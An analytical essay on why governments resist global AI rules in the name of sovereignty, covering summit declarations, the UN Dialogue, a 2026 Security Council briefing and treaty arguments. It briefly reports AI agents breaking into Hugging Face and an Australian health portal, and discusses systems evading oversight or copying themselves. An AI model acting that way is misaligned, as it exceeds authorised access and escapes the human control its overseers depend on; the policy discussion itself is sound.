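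But a summit can only explain when the governments announced something, not why they chose AI. Trump and Xi could have announced an AI dialogue when they met in South Korea in October 2025, but they didn't. The most obvious difference seven months later was a model that could break into banks and government databases. It seems that officials' alarm put AI on the agenda, and the summits then determined the talks' dates, their modest form and the involvement of trade negotiators. Public fear probably made it easier for Trump to accept the result and speak approvingly of it, but nothing in the public record shows that this fear changed what either government asked for or agreed to.

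## Why governments resist global AI rules in the name of sovereignty

The United States and China can make promises only for themselves, but a dangerous AI system could be developed or do damage in another country. Since 2023, governments have therefore also discussed common rules at AI summits and the UN. These talks repeatedly run into the problem that rules strict enough to keep machines under human control need someone to enforce them. Governments that fear losing authority to machines may be just as unwilling to give it up to inspectors.

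If governments agreed to ban AI systems that people can't switch off, each would want to know whether the others were complying. The more certainty they wanted, the more each would have to let foreigners inspect its AI work and make decisions about it.

| Rule | How other states would know about compliance | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of principles | They wouldn't | Nothing |
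| Duty to report incidents | The state's own reports | Some secrecy |
| Common tests that each government runs itself | Test results | Freedom to choose its own tests |
| Foreign inspectors | Visits to laboratories and data centres | Control over who enters, and some secrets |
| International authority that licenses training | The authority's records | The final decision on what its companies build |

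Outside the European Union, no agreement between governments on AI goes beyond the second row of the table. People who fear that an uncontrolled AI could end human self-government won't be satisfied with a declaration, so their fear should push governments toward the stronger commitments lower in the table. But each stronger commitment also gives opponents at home a better argument that the remedy is itself a loss of sovereignty.

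### How loss of control entered the summit texts and left them

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three.

| Summit | Wording closest to loss of control | Who endorsed it | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No participating country |
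| Seoul, May 2024 | "capability or propensity to evade human oversight" | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | No major AI power |

The Bletchley Declaration was the first summit text to warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from AI. It also protected national authority by letting each government choose its own response, because approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had announced the summit in June 2023, a week after leading researchers and company heads publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. The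 declaration's warning is therefore more likely to have come from experts than from voters.

In Seoul, ministers described the danger more precisely, listing manipulation, deception and a system copying itself without human permission. They planned to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. This promise didn't require any government to give up authority. The Chinese government took part in Seoul but didn't endorse the ministers' statement, and it gave no public reason.

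The control clause disappeared in Paris, and the governments did not agree on thresholds, although new evidence was available. As Anthropic noted in a statement on the summit, nearly 100 experts had just published a report that discussed "loss of control" scenarios. The governments at Bletchley had commissioned the report.

The United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris for different reasons. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned other governments against excessive regulation of American companies. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, later praised this as a move "from safety to opportunity" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and said too little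 about national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which it denied.

The New Delhi declaration was voluntary and general enough for the United States to endorse. In the same week, Kratsios told an audience there that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The endorsement was consistent with his statement because the declaration imposed no binding rules.

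Public opinion can't easily explain why governments removed the clause. Trippenbach and colleagues found that concern about losing control stayed at around 60% between 2023 and 2025, while governments dropped the subject from their joint texts. The change of president in Washington is a better explanation. France and India also wanted their summits to attract investment and spread the use of AI, and a text for 80 countries has to suit more interests than a text for 28. But the number of signatories can't be the whole reason, since the two most important governments had accepted the clause in 2023.

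Language about human control of AI returned in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach, when 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human direction. But fewer governments signed this declaration than the one at Bletchley.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN has included every state in its discussion of AI governance by giving that discussion very little power. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue meets once a year, but neither can make binding rules.

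Washington objected anyway. Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026) reports that the United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel in February 2026. The other was Paraguay. The Chinese newspaper calls this a vote to establish the panel, but the Assembly had done that the previous August and was now approving the 40 members. The Trump administration, in office both times, had let the advisory body be created but then voted against appointing anyone to it. American representatives said that the UN should not dictate AI governance.

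Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. António Guterres told them that the question was whether people would govern AI together "or let it govern us". Human oversight was on the agenda, but it wasn't most governments' top priority. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports on more than 1,500 written submissions sent to the UN beforehand by governments, companies, academics and campaigners. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and infrastructure) first, while most of the other groups put safety first.

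This is some of the most direct evidence that governments and the people who lobby them rank the danger differently. It is weaker evidence about the general public, because people who write to a UN consultation are unusually interested in the subject. Governments may also have ranked safety lower because most have no advanced laboratory to control.

The Dialogue's co-chairs published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where they saw views converging. These are AI's promise and its wider effects on society; the gap between countries that can build AI and those that can't; human rights and the protection of children; and the need for cooperation, because nobody can govern AI alone. None of them mentions keeping machines under human control. The delegates met days before the Hugging Face breach, so the list doesn't show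 how they would have ranked the danger of losing that control afterwards.

UN officials and speakers tried to reassure governments that they were not building a regulator. A speaker from the UN's intellectual property agency told the Geneva meeting that making national systems work together was not about "creating a single governance model", according to a machine transcript from the United Nations. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), the UN gets its legitimacy from including everyone, but this also makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, calling agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". The next Dialogue's co-chairs are supposed to seek common understandings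 in New York in May 2027.

### The Security Council briefing

The UN Security Council first discussed AI in July 2023. According to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*, China did not want AI to become a "runaway horse", and the United States worried about censorship and repression. On 23 September 2026, the council heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer. Yoshua Bengio of the UN panel also spoke.

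Altman said that AI could make decisions people no longer understood or controlled, and that the most important choices about it "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He also warned that anyone who claimed to be the only safe guardian of the technology could use that belief "to justify almost anything else" (Legit.ng, *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council*, 2026).

Amodei made more specific requests, which Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists:

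- a ban, agreed between states, on making biological weapons with AI;
- shared standards for model tests;
- stronger systems of evaluation and verification;
- international reporting of serious safety incidents.

Bengio disputed the companies' account of why they don't slow down by themselves. He said governments should not accept that a race traps them, because "the race is not a law of nature". Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Amodei promised his company would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe.

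The French foreign minister called for an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Kratsios answered that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator" but by sovereign nations, responsible companies and "free people who refuse to be ruled by fear", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*.

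Kratsios was partly objecting to something Amodei hadn't proposed. Testing standards and incident reports don't require a regulator, and within days the United States agreed to an incident channel with China. Only verification might need foreign inspectors, depending on how states did it. The United States seems to object less to sharing information than to any body that could tell it what to do. The Security Council could be such a body because its decisions can bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

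### What each government wants to protect

#### The United States

In September 2025 Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" at a Security Council meeting, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later Donald Trump told the General Assembly that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, The Korea Times reported. On 19 November 2026 he said in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to manage its "bad elements" carefully, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

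The summer's incidents came between the first of these statements and the others, but they did not change the American position on global rules. They may have changed what Trump would accept elsewhere. That same day he met Xi Jinping, and the next day Scott Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. Trump was willing to discuss human control with another president but not to let an institution enforce it.

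Competition with China is only one of several reasons the Trump administration gives for resisting global AI rules. Kratsios told the Security Council that "the American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf". Voters can't dismiss an international authority as they can Congress. This is a serious democratic argument, though it would be stronger if Congress had acted. Several AI oversight bills were still pending when he spoke.

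In New Delhi, Kratsios also argued that rules made in the name of safety increase the danger that someone will use AI for "tyrannical control", according to New India Abroad's *US totally rejects global AI governance*. He said such rules protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the market. A government with the power to approve every large model could favour the ones that suit it. But the danger of tyrannical control grows with any concentration of power, including when one company or country controls the most capable systems.

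In a session about American AI exports, he offered other countries a different idea of sovereignty, defining "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the good of one's people. A country can benefit a great deal from foreign technology, but it is less clear that a ministry renting an American model owns anything, since its supplier can change the price or stop the service.

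#### China

China presents itself as the supporter of global governance. It proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that November at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea, after Trump had left. Xi said the organization could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*.

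On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement of an intergovernmental organization for AI cooperation in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Arab48 also lists Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, and counts ten African and twelve Asian states. Guterres attended, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The article says the agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but doesn't mention any power to inspect a laboratory or stop a training run.

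WAICO therefore requires China to give up little sovereignty and gives Beijing a central place in writing the rules. The UN also suits China. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) notes that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, and China would have a veto in the Security Council.

The two governments are closer on practical measures than their speeches suggest. The July Global Times article proposed that the governments notify each other of major AI incidents and compare methods of testing advanced models. Amodei asked for much the same in September.

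#### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in binding countries to common AI rules. Its AI Act applies in 27 countries and requires that people be able to oversee and stop the systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The law presumes such risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can demand access to a model and fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The law's preamble also repeats the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which later summit texts dropped.

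The EU's AI Act shows that states can give up some authority over AI, but only within limits. Member states kept control of military, defence and national security uses, which the act doesn't cover. In November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most general models. France and Germany had promising developers of their own, and governments found it easier to regulate when most of the companies affected were foreign.

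The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a model in the EU, so American officials see a foreign parliament making rules for American laboratories without American voters having a say.

#### States that fear dependence

Most countries have no leading AI company, so their governments can expect to buy the technology from American or Chinese firms. For them, a supplier cutting off a service or raising its price is a more immediate threat than a machine escaping human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) calls "who controls the infrastructure on which AI depends" a political question that the Dialogue must address. Guterres said in New Delhi that a few countries and "the whims of a few billionaires" should not decide the technology's future.

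Sovereignty gives these governments a reason to want global rules, because without such rules they have no say. It can also make them wary of strict limits, which might keep them from ever catching up. China is courting them with membership of WAICO and the United States with exports, but neither offer would protect them from an accident in an American or Chinese laboratory.

### The case for shared limits

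A treaty takes away part of a state's right to decide, but the state can usually withdraw, as five countries did from the landmine treaty when they feared Russia. If a machine that nobody could stop took control, the state would lose its ability to decide and have no way to regain it. The right to decide is worth little without that ability.

A state doesn't necessarily lose sovereignty by making a promise to other states. In 1921 Germany refused to let the steamship *Wimbledon* carry weapons through the Kiel Canal, although the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all countries at peace with Germany. Germany argued that its sovereignty entitled it to stay neutral in a nearby war. The Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this in 1923, ruling that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". By this reasoning, Germany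 had used its sovereignty when it signed the treaty. But the example is awkward for supporters of an AI treaty, because Germany had signed under threat of invasion. Weaker states might feel that they had as little choice about AI rules written in Washington or Beijing.

Bengio told the Security Council that states face a threat that "none can contain alone". There is some evidence for this. An American company's AI agent broke into Australia's health data portal, and even excellent Australian AI laws would not have prevented it.

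States have also accepted inspectors in other fields. About 180 of them let the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, including the United States, China and Russia, and its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military sites. In 2023 they confirmed that members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared. Unlike the Baruch Plan, these arrangements leave states and companies as the owners of the nuclear and chemical plants.

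States kept some control over inspections even under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever made such a demand. The 1998 US law that implemented the convention allowed the president to refuse an inspection that threatened national security, and it forbade inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

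The historical part of this case is solid, but the claim about AI is much less certain. Companies have briefly lost control of their agents, but no state has lost its sovereignty to a machine. Someone who thinks this will never happen has no reason to accept a foreign inspector to prevent it.

### The case against

Opponents can accept that the danger is real and still doubt that a treaty would reduce it. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, but an AI inspector would have to find out what a company had trained on chips that have many other uses, and whether the resulting system would obey people in untested situations. A thorough inspector would also learn secrets valuable to rivals.

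Experience gives this objection some support. The Soviet Union ran a secret germ weapons programme while party to a treaty that had no inspectors. Iraq hid a nuclear programme despite a treaty that did have them, partly at a site they visited regularly. States gave the inspectors wider powers after Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed the programme, which suggests that verification can improve. There is no evidence either way for AI, because no government has yet let foreign inspectors check an advanced AI laboratory under a treaty.

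A limit on AI capability would also affect countries unequally, because it would preserve the leader's advantage. Nuclear history is good evidence that resentment of such an arrangement lasts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons while the other members promise not to acquire them. India called the treaty discriminatory, never joined, and built its own bomb. An AI treaty that seemed to divide countries permanently into makers and customers could draw the same complaint.

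The last objection concerns who defines the risk. *AI's greatest risk* (Inquirer, 2025), by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that countries now compete to define it. In his account, Americans stress the existential risks of frontier models, which makes American companies indispensable to controlling those risks. Europeans stress ethics, where they have experience as regulators, and China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western control of the subject. He concludes that a single framework is neither achievable nor necessary, and he would let different systems of rules compete.

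His description fits the positions governments took in 2026, but it doesn't show that the risks are invented. Competing rules also work poorly against an agent that crosses borders, because the state with the weakest rules could endanger all the others.

One reason to resist a global AI authority is that it could be abused. China's minister of state security counts political rumours among the risks of AI, and an authority that accepted his definition could help governments silence critics. Inspections could also be used for spying. During the 1990s American intelligence used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, as American newspapers revealed in 1999. A Chinese official could cite that case against letting Americans into a Shanghai laboratory, and an American official could easily imagine China using inspections to spy on the United States.

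These objections apply much less to reporting incidents and comparing tests, where the positions overlap. Amodei and the Global Times support both, and Kratsios told the Security Council that he favoured sharing best practice. But a duty to report would not stop a government or company determined to build a system it couldn't control. To stop it, other states would need inspectors or an authority that could forbid the project, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to accept either.
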